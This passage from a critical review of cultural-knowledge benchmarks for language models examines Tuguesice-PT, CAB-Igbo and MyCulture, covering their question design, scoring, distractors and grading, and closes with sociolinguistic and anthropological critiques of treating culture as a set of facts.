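Branco and colleagues gave their question writers fifteen guidelines in three groups. Under the first group, which concerns form, a question should be short and factual, with a single unambiguous answer. This rules out most of the generic questions that Branco and colleagues dislike in BLEnD. "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" is acceptable, but "What is the main form of public transportation in large cities?" is not.

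The second group requires an insider's point of view. Anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know the answer, so "Who was the first king?" is acceptable, but a question about the founder of the newspaper *Diário de Notícias* is not. The guidelines don't define Portuguese culture, because the team wanted the writers' questions to show what the writers consider part of it.

The third group is meant to make the set better at telling models apart. Writers should avoid the country's name and other proper names, and ideally ask questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong. The answer should also differ from the one a Brazilian or an Angolan would give. "When was the most recent democratic regime established?" meets this condition, but a question about the name of the long 20th-century dictatorship doesn't, presumably because Brazil also had one called the Estado Novo.

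Some of these rules conflict. A question must have only one possible answer, and the answer can't depend on context missing from the question, but the country is often missing. The guidelines give 1869 as the correct answer to "When was slavery abolished?", but a Brazilian would correctly say 1888. The rules are consistent only if people assume the questions are about Portugal, and Silva and colleagues do describe the questions as an exchange between two people born and raised there.

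Nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions independently, after a trial round. A separate team removed duplicates and checked the rest against the guidelines. *Beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, a poster from the same project, reports 1,054 proposed question-and-answer pairs, of which two adjudicators processed 500. The project team shares the finished set only on request, to keep it out of training data.

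Branco and colleagues criticize other benchmarks for testing encyclopedic facts, but many of their own examples do the same, asking about kings, finance ministers and the dates of revolutions. Silva and colleagues add the longest bridge and the northernmost city. Encyclopedias cover all of these, so web training data probably includes most of the answers.

### What the models scored when told the country

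Branco and colleagues tested seven models on each question twice, once with the question alone and once after an instruction telling the model to assume that it was a Portuguese person, born and raised in Portugal, and that the question was about Portugal. They call this instruction an "oracle". For comparison, they built BLEnD-PT, a set of 232 questions. They machine-translated part of BLEnD into Portuguese, corrected the translations and supplied the answers for Portugal.

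Two of the models, both called Gervásio, are Llama models trained further on European Portuguese. The larger one is based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, according to its model card, *Gervásio 70B PTPT*. Sabiá had similar training on Brazilian Portuguese.

| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question only | Tuguesice-PT, told to assume Portugal | BLEnD-PT, question only | BLEnD-PT, told to assume Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
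| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.78% | 77.68% | 55.17% | 54.74% |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.76% | 60.86% | 51.72% | 53.45% |
| Llama 70B | 25.69% | 63.30% | 50.00% | 51.29% |
| Mistral 24B | 15.60% | 57.19% | 43.97% | 46.98% |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.31% | 38.53% | 41.81% | 42.67% |
| Llama 8B | 9.79% | 40.37% | 40.52% | 43.97% |
| Sabiá 7B | 7.95% | 27.83% | 19.83% | 31.03% |

The instruction raised Gemini's correct answers on Tuguesice-PT from 117 to 254, but on BLEnD-PT they fell from 128 to 127. The BLEnD-PT questions already name Portugal, so the instruction added no information there. It helped on Tuguesice-PT because those questions don't mention that they are about Portugal.

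Branco and colleagues expect their set to stay useful for longer than BLEnD-PT because the scores without the instruction are lower. But when the prompt gives the country, the larger models score higher on Tuguesice-PT than on BLEnD-PT. Gemini scores 78% on Tuguesice-PT and 55% on BLEnD-PT, and Llama 70B scores 63% and 51%. The low scores therefore come mostly from the missing country, not from obscure questions. A chatbot developer could remove much of the difficulty by stating in the prompt where the user lives.

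Sabiá got 26 more questions right on BLEnD-PT with the instruction, even though those questions already named the country. The instruction also sets a role, a variety of Portuguese and a currency, and any of these may have changed how Sabiá worded its answers. Part of its gain on Tuguesice-PT may have the same cause. The two sets also differ in their topics and writers, so a cleaner experiment would delete "in Portugal" from the BLEnD-PT questions and test the models again.

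These models are not recent, but in April 2026 the public leaderboard, PORTULAN CLARIN's *CLARIN-PT-LDB*, listed only the five Gervásio, Llama and Mistral models from the table.

### A gap of 46 questions and a gap of five

The main claim for the new design is that it separates models specialized in a culture from models that aren't. The evidence is the gap between each Gervásio model and the Llama model it came from. Without the instruction, the gap on Tuguesice-PT is 14.07 points for the 70B pair and 1.52 for the 8B pair. On BLEnD-PT, the gaps are 1.72 and 1.29 points.

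On Tuguesice-PT, the larger Gervásio answered 130 questions correctly and its Llama counterpart 84, a difference of 46. The smaller Gervásio answered 37 correctly and its Llama counterpart 32, a difference of five. On BLEnD-PT, the gaps are four questions for the larger pair and three for the smaller pair.

Only questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly help to decide which is better. The evidence for the larger Gervásio is weakest if it and Llama were never right on the same question. In that case 214 questions would count, split 130 to 84, and 214 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about twice in a thousand tries. Any overlap would make the evidence stronger, so this gap is very unlikely to be luck.

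The smaller Gervásio answered five more questions correctly than the Llama model it is based on. The evidence for an improvement would be strongest if Gervásio had also answered every question that Llama got right. Even that would be weak evidence, because two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result one time in 16, as often as five coin tosses all land on the same side. Tuguesice-PT therefore clearly separates one specialized model from its base model, but does not show whether the other pair differs.

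With the instruction, both Gervásio models fall slightly behind, by eight and six questions. The set separates the larger pair only when the country is unstated. The experiment therefore supports the guideline about not naming Portugal, but provides little evidence for or against the other fourteen.

The scoring adds some noise because an answer counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, ignoring capitalization. One of the approved sample questions asks how many World Cups the national football team has won. Portugal had won none when the students wrote their questions. If the reference answer is "0", a model that assumes the question is about Brazil and lists the years Brazil won would get the point, because 1970 and 2002 both contain a zero. If the reference answer is "none", a model that writes "zero" would be marked wrong.

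The rule also gives credit to answers that list several countries. "1910 in Portugal, 1889 in Brazil" gets the point for the republican revolution, as it should, although the model didn't default to Portugal. A clarifying question about which country the user means gets no point. The team also cut answers off at 64 tokens, or a few dozen words, so a response with a long introduction may end before it gets to the answer.

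### Knowing the answer and assuming the country

The score with the instruction roughly measures a model's knowledge of Portugal, while the score without it also depends on whether the model answers for Portugal by default. Dividing the second score by the first gives a rough estimate of how often a model that can give the Portuguese answer does so without the instruction. The ratio is 65% for the larger Gervásio, 46% for Gemini and 41% for the larger Llama. The further training seems to have made Gervásio more likely to answer for Portugal by default, but not to have taught it more of the facts in this set.

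Whether that is an improvement depends on who is asking. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, and Vieira, Calvo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALBA* that training data and benchmarks for Portuguese are mostly Brazilian. A model that assumes Brazil will be right about most people who write to it in Portuguese, but it will give people in Portugal the wrong date for their revolution. Some questions, like the one about the capital, can read the same in both varieties of the language, so no single answer will satisfy everyone.

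Models also give American answers when asked in languages other than English. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) put 44 questions that name no country to 32 models in twelve languages, asking for example about the legal drinking age and the emergency phone number. Outside English, about 50% of responses included the American answer, although it was correct for only 26% of the local cases. Often the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one.

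Among countries with the same language, the models favoured those with larger populations, including Brazil. The wording of the questions may have contributed to this. Where dialects differed and neither version was more official, the translators had to use the dialect of the most populous country, so some Portuguese questions may have sounded Brazilian.

Tuguesice-PT records only whether an answer is right, so its scores don't show which country a wrong answer belongs to. "1889" and "1776" both count as wrong dates for the republican revolution, but only 1889 suggests that the model answered about Brazil. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) handles this better for questions in English and Chinese, because people read each answer and recorded which jurisdiction it assumed.

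In a real conversation, a model usually has more context than a single question. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models use hints about the user's country. In their test conversations, a user might mention a French shop or write a phone number in the French format, and then ask what temperature a picture shows. After one hint, the best model from each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and after two it was almost always right. But the same models were much less reliable at answering in that country's units. When prompted to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models nearly closed the gap. A wrong answer on Tuguesice-PT could have the same cause. The model may recognize European Portuguese and know the date but fail to connect the two.

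Working out what a speaker has left unsaid is part of understanding context, so Tuguesice-PT comes a little closer to testing nuance than BLEnD does. However, a model that assumed Portugal whenever it saw Portuguese would pass this part of the test without reading any context. Pairs of questions would detect such a model. For example, one question could use *autocarro*, the word for a bus in Portugal, and the other *ônibus*, the Brazilian word, and the model would have to change its answer accordingly. *MAPLE* (2026) similarly pairs each question that doesn't name a place with a second place where the answer is different, but the surrounding context tells the model the place, so it doesn't have to infer it from the user's choice of words.

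Even with such pairs, every answer would still be a name, a number or a date, so the questions would test little understanding of the culture. A model could answer them all correctly without being able to explain why a Portuguese family still argues about the 1974 revolution at Christmas.

### Whether to ask in English or in the local language

Tuguesice-PT is entirely in Portuguese, so it can't show whether the models would know more about Portugal in English. On BLEnD, GPT-4.1 did better in the local language than in English for China, but worse for Ireland. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Masked Advantage* that two effects oppose each other. A model may handle English better in general but recall local knowledge more easily in the local language.

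To separate the two, they tested 79 models in 13 languages, from French to Telugu, on two kinds of multiple-choice questions. General questions require no local knowledge, while culture-specific ones do. The models answered both kinds in English and in the local language. Because the two kinds may differ in difficulty, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare percentages directly. They assumed that the probability of a correct answer is

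*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *b*))),

where *b* is the difficulty of the question, whatever its language, and *θ* is the model's ability on that kind of question in that language. They then calculated

knowledge gap = (*θ*local − *θ*English on culture-specific questions) − (*θ*local − *θ*English on general questions).

The second bracket measures how well the model handles the language. Subtracting it should leave only the advantage of accessing local knowledge through the local language.

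On general questions, no model did better in a local language than in English. The average difference in ability was 0.79, enough to lower a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 70% in English to about 51%. On culture-specific questions, models did better in the local language for Chinese and French but not for most of the others. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. In Telugu and Nepali, for example, the models' ability was 1.22 lower than in English on general questions but only 0.27 lower on culture-specific ones, a knowledge gap of 0.95. The closed models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost little ability outside English, and they did better in the local language on most of the culture-specific questions even without correcting for the difference on general questions.

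The gap could also come from the language in which each question was first written. The general questions come from a benchmark written mostly in English, so their local versions are translations. The culture-specific questions were written in the local language, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, or if models remember some originals from training, each kind of question will be easier in its original language. This alone would produce a positive knowledge gap. Native speakers checked the English translations and the team dropped the poor ones, which helps with translation problems but not with memorization. Testing models on general questions first written in Telugu or Greek would help show how much of the gap remains.

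The culture-specific questions also begin by naming the country, so the results measure what a model can recall when the country is given. Without the name, the local language would also hint at which country is meant, and its advantage would probably be larger.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five models with extra training in Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five did better on culture-specific questions in that language than in English. But compared with general models tested in the same language, the Greek and Polish models had a larger knowledge gap, while the Persian and Arabic models had a slightly smaller one. Like the larger Gervásio, the Persian and Arabic models seem to have improved on local questions mainly for reasons other than added local knowledge.

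## CAB-Igbo: choosing an answer compared with explaining it

A model can pass any item in BLEnD, CulturalBench or Tuguesice-PT with a few words or a single choice. CAB-Igbo, which Uzor and colleagues published in October 2026, also asks for explanations. Its 296 questions are about the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria whose language has roughly 30 million speakers. Models answer each question twice, once by choosing among four options and once by writing two to four sentences without seeing the options.

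The questions cover food, festivals and religion, kinship, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five lobes. Others ask why a family may bury a child without mourning rites, which requires connecting the burial to *ogbanje*, the belief that certain children die and return to the same mother repeatedly. A native Igbo speaker and an Igbo linguist designed and reviewed the questions, and the makers revised or removed any item on which native speakers disagreed.

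### Wrong options that stand for a misunderstanding

CAB-Igbo has diagnostic distractors, which means that each wrong option represents a particular misunderstanding. A model's wrong choice should then show how it misread the culture. The makers sorted the 888 distractors into four types:

| Type of distractor | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Western default | Reads Igbo culture through Western assumptions, such as individualism | 292 |
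| Shallow description | Gives the surface of a custom without its meaning | 256 |
| Neighbouring-group substitution | Replaces the Igbo custom with a Yoruba or Hausa one | 174 |
| Pan-African generalization | Replaces it with a stereotype about Africa as a whole | 166 |

Uzor and colleagues illustrate the first type with the proverb *E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke*, which means that people share resources among the extended family first and then within the nuclear family. In the Western-default option, resources must be "strictly divided into equal individual portions, disregarding family hierarchies", for the sake of "absolute egalitarianism". A pan-African option for the same proverb might be that the whole village owns everything in common, and a substitution might be a Yoruba rule for dividing an inheritance.

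Educators have long used diagnostic distractors. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes how test makers interviewed students and, where they could, turned the students' misconceptions into wrong options. The makers of CAB-Igbo seem to have started from categories of error instead, without first collecting the mistakes that models make.

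Distractors are also useful for diagnosing errors only when a model picks them. In English, GPT-4o mini answered 98.2% of the 296 questions correctly, so it made only about five errors, too few to show whether it mostly picks Western or pan-African distractors when it is wrong.

### The same 59 questions in both formats

Uzor and colleagues tested eight models in three language conditions: all in English, English instructions with an Igbo question, and all in Igbo. A native-speaking linguist graded the open answers to 59 of the questions, so nearly every model had 177 graded answers. The linguist gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four criteria: cultural accuracy, richness, language quality and fit with the situation.

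On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, picked the right option 87.0% of the time (154 answers) but got full marks for accuracy on 2.3% of its explanations (four). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2% and 26.0% on the same two measures. No other model got full marks on more than 4.5% of its explanations.

The multiple-choice scores below come from all 296 questions, and the accuracy scores from the 59:

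| Model | Choice, all English | Choice, Igbo question | Choice, all Igbo | Accuracy of explanations (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 0.531 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 90.2% | 91.1% | 0.062 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.7% | 86.6% | 0.074 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 90.7% | 74.4% | 0.102 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.1% | 0.062 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 60.0% | 51.5% | 0.034 |
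| LLaMA 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 53.7% | 64.8% | 0.006 |

The eighth model, GPT-OSS 20B, ran out of tokens while reasoning and left 60% of the multiple-choice items blank. It got 97% of the rest right.

Uzor and colleagues take LLaMA 3.3 70B's fall from 99.0% to 46.1% as a case of a model that is fluent but culturally foreign, but missing cultural knowledge can't explain most of the drop. The model still scored 91.6% on the Igbo questions when the instructions were in English, and fell to 46.1% on the same questions when the instructions were also in Igbo. A linguist later found minor phrasing problems in the Igbo instructions, which may have contributed.

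For six of the eight models, the accuracy of the explanations didn't change significantly between English and Igbo questions. Uzor and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was already missing in English. That is probably right, although scores this close to zero have little room to fall. The quality of the language was worse in Igbo for five models, and the two smallest often repeated the same words over and over.

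Gemini did better in Igbo. It earned 12% of the possible accuracy points in English, 29% when the question was in Igbo and 39% when everything was in Igbo. Its multiple-choice score barely changed, so a multiple-choice quiz alone would not have shown the improvement. Gemini may have improved because models recall local knowledge more easily in the local language, as Zhang and colleagues found. The linguist may also have been more willing to credit answers that used the proper Igbo terms.

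The models also answered the multiple-choice questions in the role of various people, such as a professor or a widowed woman, from either Imo or Ebonyi. Imo is the reference point for standard Igbo and has a large presence online, while Ebonyi's dialect has little. Each model's accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the two states, and Uzor and colleagues infer that the state names mean nothing to the models. They also point out that the test is flawed because the right option is the same for both states. Someone who knew every difference between Imo and Ebonyi would get the same score in both roles. The makers had also tried to avoid questions whose answers vary by region. The test therefore couldn't have detected regional knowledge. Such knowledge might have appeared in open answers written in these roles, but the linguist didn't grade any.

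### One linguist and one model judge

GPT-4o mini's 2.3% counts only answers with full marks, but including partial credit makes little difference. The model averaged 0.062 points over 177 answers, or 11 points in total. Its four fully correct answers account for eight of those points, so at most three other answers earned anything. Counting every answer with at least one point would raise GPT-4o mini to 4% and Gemini to 27%.

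The linguist gave surprisingly few scores of 1. Under the rubric, an answer earns 1 point if it is partly accurate or superficial, and in English the linguist labelled more answers as shallow than as Western defaults. Graders were also instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt. A more generous grader could have given many more 1s, but there is no way to estimate how many with only one grader.

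The scores for accuracy and richness were identical for every answer. Uzor and colleagues argue that an answer can't be rich if its premise is false. This explains why inaccurate answers also got zero for richness, but not why the scores matched for the roughly one hundred answers that earned points for accuracy. Some of those should have been accurate but sparse, especially with a limit of four sentences. The scores for fit also add little information, because for Gemini, GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS 120B, the average for fit equals half the average for language plus the share of fully correct answers, to within 0.003. The four criteria seem to have recorded only two judgments, whether the answer was fluent and whether it was right.

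Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the other seven models' answers. They measured its agreement with the linguist using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.83 for language quality, 0.11 for accuracy and 0.10 for richness. The linguist gave the answers an average accuracy score of 0.054, while Gemini gave them 0.574.

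Some of the agreement on language was easy to reach, because a judge hardly needs to know Igbo to mark down an answer that repeats one word dozens of times. On accuracy, the linguist gave zero to at least 94% of the answers, so kappa depends heavily on the few dozen that scored higher. If the linguist was right, Gemini was a poor choice for judging accuracy, since by the same standard it could explain only about a quarter of the questions itself. But comparing Gemini with one linguist can't show how much of the difference comes from Gemini being lenient and how much from the linguist being strict. Uzor and colleagues plan to have two people grade 100 to 200 items to find out.

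### Whether the options gave the answers away

Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple choice rewards pattern matching and makes it look like understanding. Some evidence for this comes from outside their comparison. LLaMA 3.1 8B got 96.3% in English on CAB-Igbo, but *Apertus 1.5* reports only 67.2% for the same model on CulturalBench. Igbo funerals and proverbs are unlikely to be better documented than the average CulturalBench topic, so CAB-Igbo's answer options probably make its questions easier.

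The distractor for the proverb suggests how a model could choose the right answer without knowing the proverb. *Assessing the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions Using GPT-4 and Rule-Based Methods* (2023) lists absolute wording as a common flaw in test questions, because students know that options with words like "never" or "always" are almost always false. The distractor's "strictly" and "absolute" give the same hint. Anyone with a vague idea of African kinship could also guess that an Igbo proverb about sharing is unlikely to mean that people should disregard family hierarchies.

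The categories of wrong options may help a model guess the right one. Nearly every question has a Western-default option, and most have a shallow one. A model that rejected both types would usually be left with two options and would score around 50%. To reach 96%, it would also have to tell Igbo customs from Yoruba, Hausa and generically African ones, or use other clues, such as the right answer being more detailed than the rest.

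Researchers can measure such clues by showing a model only the options, without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose answers this way. It picked the right answer 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options, where random guessing would score 10%. Uzor and colleagues don't report such a test, so pattern matching remains a plausible guess.

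A model that scores high without seeing the question may still be using cultural knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the reasoning that models wrote while answering without the question. Some of it was shallow, such as picking the number that looked messiest. But the models often tried to infer the missing question. When they did this on a school science test and chose the correct answer, they had guessed the question's meaning 83% of the time. Four options about dividing goods among relatives would likewise suggest a question about sharing, but a model would still need some knowledge to pick the Igbo version.

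### Recognizing and recalling

People also recognize a name on a list more easily than they recall it, so a model that is better at choosing answers than explaining them isn't necessarily pattern matching. *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that the difference may be larger for language models, because checking an answer can require only a single "true" or "false", while writing one takes a long series of choices in which difficulties add up.

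*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) uses this difference to separate missing knowledge from failed recall. GPT-4o first had to name who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers, then pick the answer from four options. If it recognized authors it had failed to name, it presumably had the knowledge but couldn't retrieve it. By the same logic, Gemini knew a great deal about Igbo culture, because it must have picked the right option for at least 126 of the 131 items (out of 177) that it failed to explain fully. This logic holds only if the options don't give the answer away.

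Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search the same questions about the day's news, both with five answer options and without any. Accuracy averaged 87% with options and about 71% without. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points and GPT-4o mini, which lost 85 points on the Igbo questions, lost 22. The general difficulty of answering without options therefore seems to explain only part of the Igbo gap, although the news questions called for a name or a figure, not an explanation.

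The gap doesn't depend on CAB-Igbo's linguist either. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) asked models about photographs from 12 African countries, including 501 questions in Igbo and English. All the models did much worse without answer options, even in English. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than any Gemini model in CAB-Igbo.

Some of the Igbo questions may not work without their answer options. In one, the model must say "which of the following criteria" defines a good death. Uzor and colleagues say they asked the exact same question in both formats, so the open version would have referred to a list that wasn't there. A model that named a true criterion other than the expected one could then have scored zero.

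GPT-4o mini was more than two years old when CAB-Igbo came out, and the two smallest LLaMA models also date from 2024. In the news experiment, the stronger models' scores fell least when the answer options were removed, so current models would probably narrow the gap on Igbo culture. They have no room to improve on the English multiple-choice questions, where even the 8B models are at the ceiling.

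### MyCulture: open answers with the statements still showing

Uzor and colleagues took the paired design from *MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025), a Malaysian benchmark. It has 1,326 questions in Malay about arts, dress, customs, entertainment, food and religion, each asked in two formats, for a total of 2,652 items. The questions cover several of the country's ethnic and religious groups.

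Hew and colleagues call the second format open-ended, but the model still sees everything it needs for the answer. One question asks which of these statements about traditional Malaysian food are true:

1. Nasi lemak (coconut rice) comes with sambal and egg.
2. Satay comes from Thailand.
3. People make rendang (a slow-cooked meat dish) for celebrations.
4. Traditional cakes are popular only in Sabah.

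The ordinary version lists four combinations, including the correct one, "1 and 3". In the open-ended version, the model has to give the combination itself. Other questions involve putting the events of Chinese New Year in order or matching costumes with Malaysian states.

All 14 models did worse in the second format:

| Model | Ordinary format | "Open-ended" format | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
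| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 38.4% | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.0% | 33.9% | 31.1 |
| SEA-LION 70B (Southeast Asian) | 64.2% | 37.9% | 26.3 |
| MaLLaM Tiny (Malaysian) | 61.4% | 18.7% | 42.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.7% | 19.4% | 17.3 |

Hew and colleagues attribute the drop to the ordinary format creating an illusion of knowledge, partly by making guessing easier. Four statements allow 15 possible combinations, so a guesser has a 6.7% chance instead of 25%. They calculate lower odds for putting four events in order (1.6%) and matching four pairs (0.17%), but these figures are too low because they count incomplete or muddled answers as possible guesses. A guesser who follows the instructions has a 1 in 24 chance (about 4.2%) on either type. After correction for guessing, GPT-4o would score about 57% in the ordinary format and 35% in the other, so guessing accounts for only about a quarter of its drop.

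The second format also requires more knowledge. In the ordinary version of the food question, a model that knows that statements 2 and 4 are false can rule out every wrong combination without knowing anything about nasi lemak or rendang. (The absolute word "only" in statement 4 is also a clue that it is false.) In the second version, the model has to judge all four statements correctly.

Some models also had trouble with the format of the answer, which has nothing to do with Malaysian culture. When Hew and colleagues made the models reply in a fixed structure, MaLLaM Tiny's score doubled to 38.2%, recovering almost half of its drop. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't keep to the structure, and its score fell from 37.2% to 2.9%.

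MyCulture therefore shows that a less helpful format lowers scores, even when the model can still see the statements. It can't show whether a model can explain a custom, because its questions don't require an explanation.

### How to find out why the scores differ

CAB-Igbo's explanation format removes the answer options, asks for a paragraph instead of a letter, and uses a person instead of an answer key to grade the response. An experiment could make these changes one at a time rather than all at once, using the same questions and current models.

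It could begin by showing the model only the answer options, to measure how much they reveal about the correct answer. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful step in which the model also guesses the missing question. It counts a correct choice as a shortcut only if that guess is wrong.

The makers could then write better distractors, of similar length and without absolute wording. The models' own wrong explanations would be a good source, since they are the closest equivalent to interviews with students. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, similarly had each reasoning model choose between the true answer and a wrong one it had written itself. The models chose the true answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If Gemini did as well on Igbo proverbs, it could recognize more correct meanings than it can explain.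 If it fell to 50%, weak distractors would account for much of its 97.2% score.

The next step would be an open question with a short answer, such as who receives a share first according to the proverb. Chandak and colleagues found that, when given the reference answer, even small models can check short answers about as reliably as people do. They also kept only questions specific enough to have a single answer without the options, which would rule out questions that ask "which of the following". A model that passed this step but failed to write a good explanation would know the fact but lack either the reasons behind it or the skill to put them into four sentences.

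Finally, Igbo adults should answer in every format, because there is no human score to compare with Gemini's 26%. Even people who have used the proverb about sharing all their lives may find it hard to explain in four sentences to a linguist who gives the lower mark when in doubt. At least two graders should mark the human and model explanations together, without knowing which are which.

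## Whether culture can be tested as a set of facts

Better distractors and a second judge to grade answers would make CAB-Igbo fairer, but some critics doubt that questions with fixed answers can capture a culture at all. Zhou and colleagues argue this from sociolinguistics, the study of how people use language in social life, and AlKhamissi and colleagues argue it from anthropology.

### What researchers admit about their own work

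In their review of 57 papers, Zhou and colleagues counted how many research teams acknowledged each limitation:

| Limitation the team acknowledged | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The data cover only a few cultures | 40% |
| The stand-in for culture, such as nationality or food, is too narrow or too coarse | 37% |
| The stand-in hides variation within a group (part of the 37%) | 28% |
| The data may contain stereotypes collected as knowledge | 14% |
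| The data treat culture as unchanging | 12% |

More teams probably have these problems than admit to them. For example, only 12% mentioned that culture changes, although any fixed set of questions about customs will go out of date.

Zhou and colleagues also identify four aims that researchers have for these systems, two concerning competence and two concerning coverage. To be competent, a system should be adaptive, changing its responses to suit the cultural context, and discerning, recognizing when people don't want that. Some dialect speakers, for example, want software to understand their dialect but not to answer in it. In its coverage, a system should be inclusive, covering many cultures, and nuanced, covering each in detail.

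Within each pair, pursuing one aim often means giving up some of the other. BLEnD covers sixteen countries and regions with shared questions, while CAB-Igbo covers one people in detail. Both mostly measure coverage. When an item opens with "In Greece", the model never has to judge for itself whether the culture matters.

### "Pop" and "soda"

Many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy, sugary drink "pop", while people elsewhere in the country say "soda". The word refers to the drink, but listeners can also use it to guess where the speaker is from. Linguists call this second kind of meaning indexicality and say "pop" indexes the Midwest.

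When people notice the pattern and start to talk about it, the word gains another meaning, so a comedian from New York can say "pop" to impersonate someone from Ohio. Zhou and colleagues point out that knowing that Midwesterners say "pop" is also cultural knowledge, and that Americans in general share it, including those who have always said "soda". This shared belief about how Midwesterners talk is a separate fact from how they do talk.

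Zhou and colleagues use this distinction against datasets that researchers extract from online discussions of culture. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The researchers collect statements of the form "In this group, people widely accept this belief."
2. Such a statement is online only because somebody thought the custom worth remarking on, perhaps in a post about culture shock.
3. Once people remark on a custom, its link to the group has become part of how they see that group.
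4. The linguist William Labov used the word "stereotype" for just this case, a way of speaking that people consciously comment on.
5. The dataset therefore records the stereotypes held by the people who wrote the posts, and only incidentally the lives of the people they wrote about.

The argument shows that the datasets leave out whatever people do without commenting on it. The collected statements may still be true, since a stereotype in Labov's sense can be harmless and true, like the one about "pop". Zhou and colleagues say they don't mean to dismiss the datasets.

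It also explains how people can keep repeating a statement after the facts behind it have changed. People describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sports. That image goes back to the immigrant working class of an industrial city, but many residents now work in health care or higher education.

Step 2 of the argument is the weakest. Someone complaining online about a landlord may mention that she left her shoes at the door, without meaning to say anything about her culture. Researchers who collected many such passing mentions would learn about the custom itself. The argument does apply to datasets built from explicit talk about cultures, which are the ones Zhou and colleagues discuss.

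They also object that the same behaviour can signal different things in different situations, a problem that better data collection wouldn't remove. In a study of an American high school, the linguist Elaine Chun described Asian American students who sometimes spoke like foreigners. A student might do this to make things easier for her immigrant parents, or to make fun of someone at school. A sentence that links one group to one practice can't record that difference.

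### Whether local people's answers are stereotypes too

BLEnD asked its annotators specific questions about their culture, such as what people eat for breakfast, instead of relying on what they chose to mention. A quiz made this way can include customs too ordinary for anyone to post about, as long as a question writer thinks of them.

Some evidence suggests that the answers reflect real similarities between places. When Myung and colleagues measured how many words the annotators' answers had in common, the closest pairs were Indonesia and West Java, the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico. Foreign clichés about Spain and Mexico have little in common, so the annotators were probably not repeating them. But part of the overlap may come from language, since Spaniards and Mexicans often use the same word, which gets the same English translation.

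BLEnD's generic questions have a milder form of the same problem, because an annotator asked what people in her country usually drink will draw on how people like her talk about themselves. Asking hundreds of people what they drank last night would avoid this. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) asked people in nine countries what defines their own culture, which invites self-description even more than BLEnD's questions.

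CulturalBench's voting rule probably strengthens the effect, since people agree most easily on a group's public image. The annotators' answers to generic questions are therefore often stereotypes in Labov's sense. Insiders hold these stereotypes about their own culture, so the answers are still worth knowing and are more useful than a tourist's impression.

The argument fails for many of the questions in Tuguesice-PT. The answer "1910" is a date, not a belief about what Portuguese people are like, so it isn't a stereotype. Knowing it suggests that a person went to school in Portugal, but a Canadian historian may know it too, and a model trained on an encyclopedia may also answer correctly.

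### Six faults in 20 benchmarks

AlKhamissi and colleagues chose 20 benchmarks by hand and examined how each one frames culture. Besides culture as knowledge and culture as preference, they describe culture as dynamics, meaning something people do in a particular situation through conversation or storytelling, and culture as bias, which concerns the stereotypes and harms in a model's output. They place most of the prominent benchmarks under knowledge or preference, and BLEnD under both knowledge and dynamics. In their view, the knowledge framing resembles the trait lists of early anthropology, which were supposed to describe a people by its customs. They note in an earlier version of the paper that the anthropologist Franz Boas was already arguing against such lists in 1911.

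They then mark each benchmark for six faults. Their table has 21 rows, although they give the number of benchmarks as 20, and the marks add up as follows:

| Fault | What it means | Benchmarks marked, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | The material overrepresents Western, urban people who spend time online | 20 |
| Annotators as representatives | A few people stand for a whole culture | 16 |
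| Moral simplification | Survey scales or yes-or-no answers replace moral judgment | 7 |
| Nations as cultures | Country borders serve as cultural borders | 6 |
| Assumed consensus | The majority's answer counts as the truth | 6 |
| Missing context | Questions leave out the history and situation behind a norm | 4 |

Some of the marks are hard to understand. CulturalBench is not marked for assumed consensus, although it drops every question on which two of the five checkers dissent. Neither CulturalBench nor BLEnD is marked for missing context, although a typical item in either is a single sentence about a whole country. The counts are therefore only a rough guide to how common each fault is.

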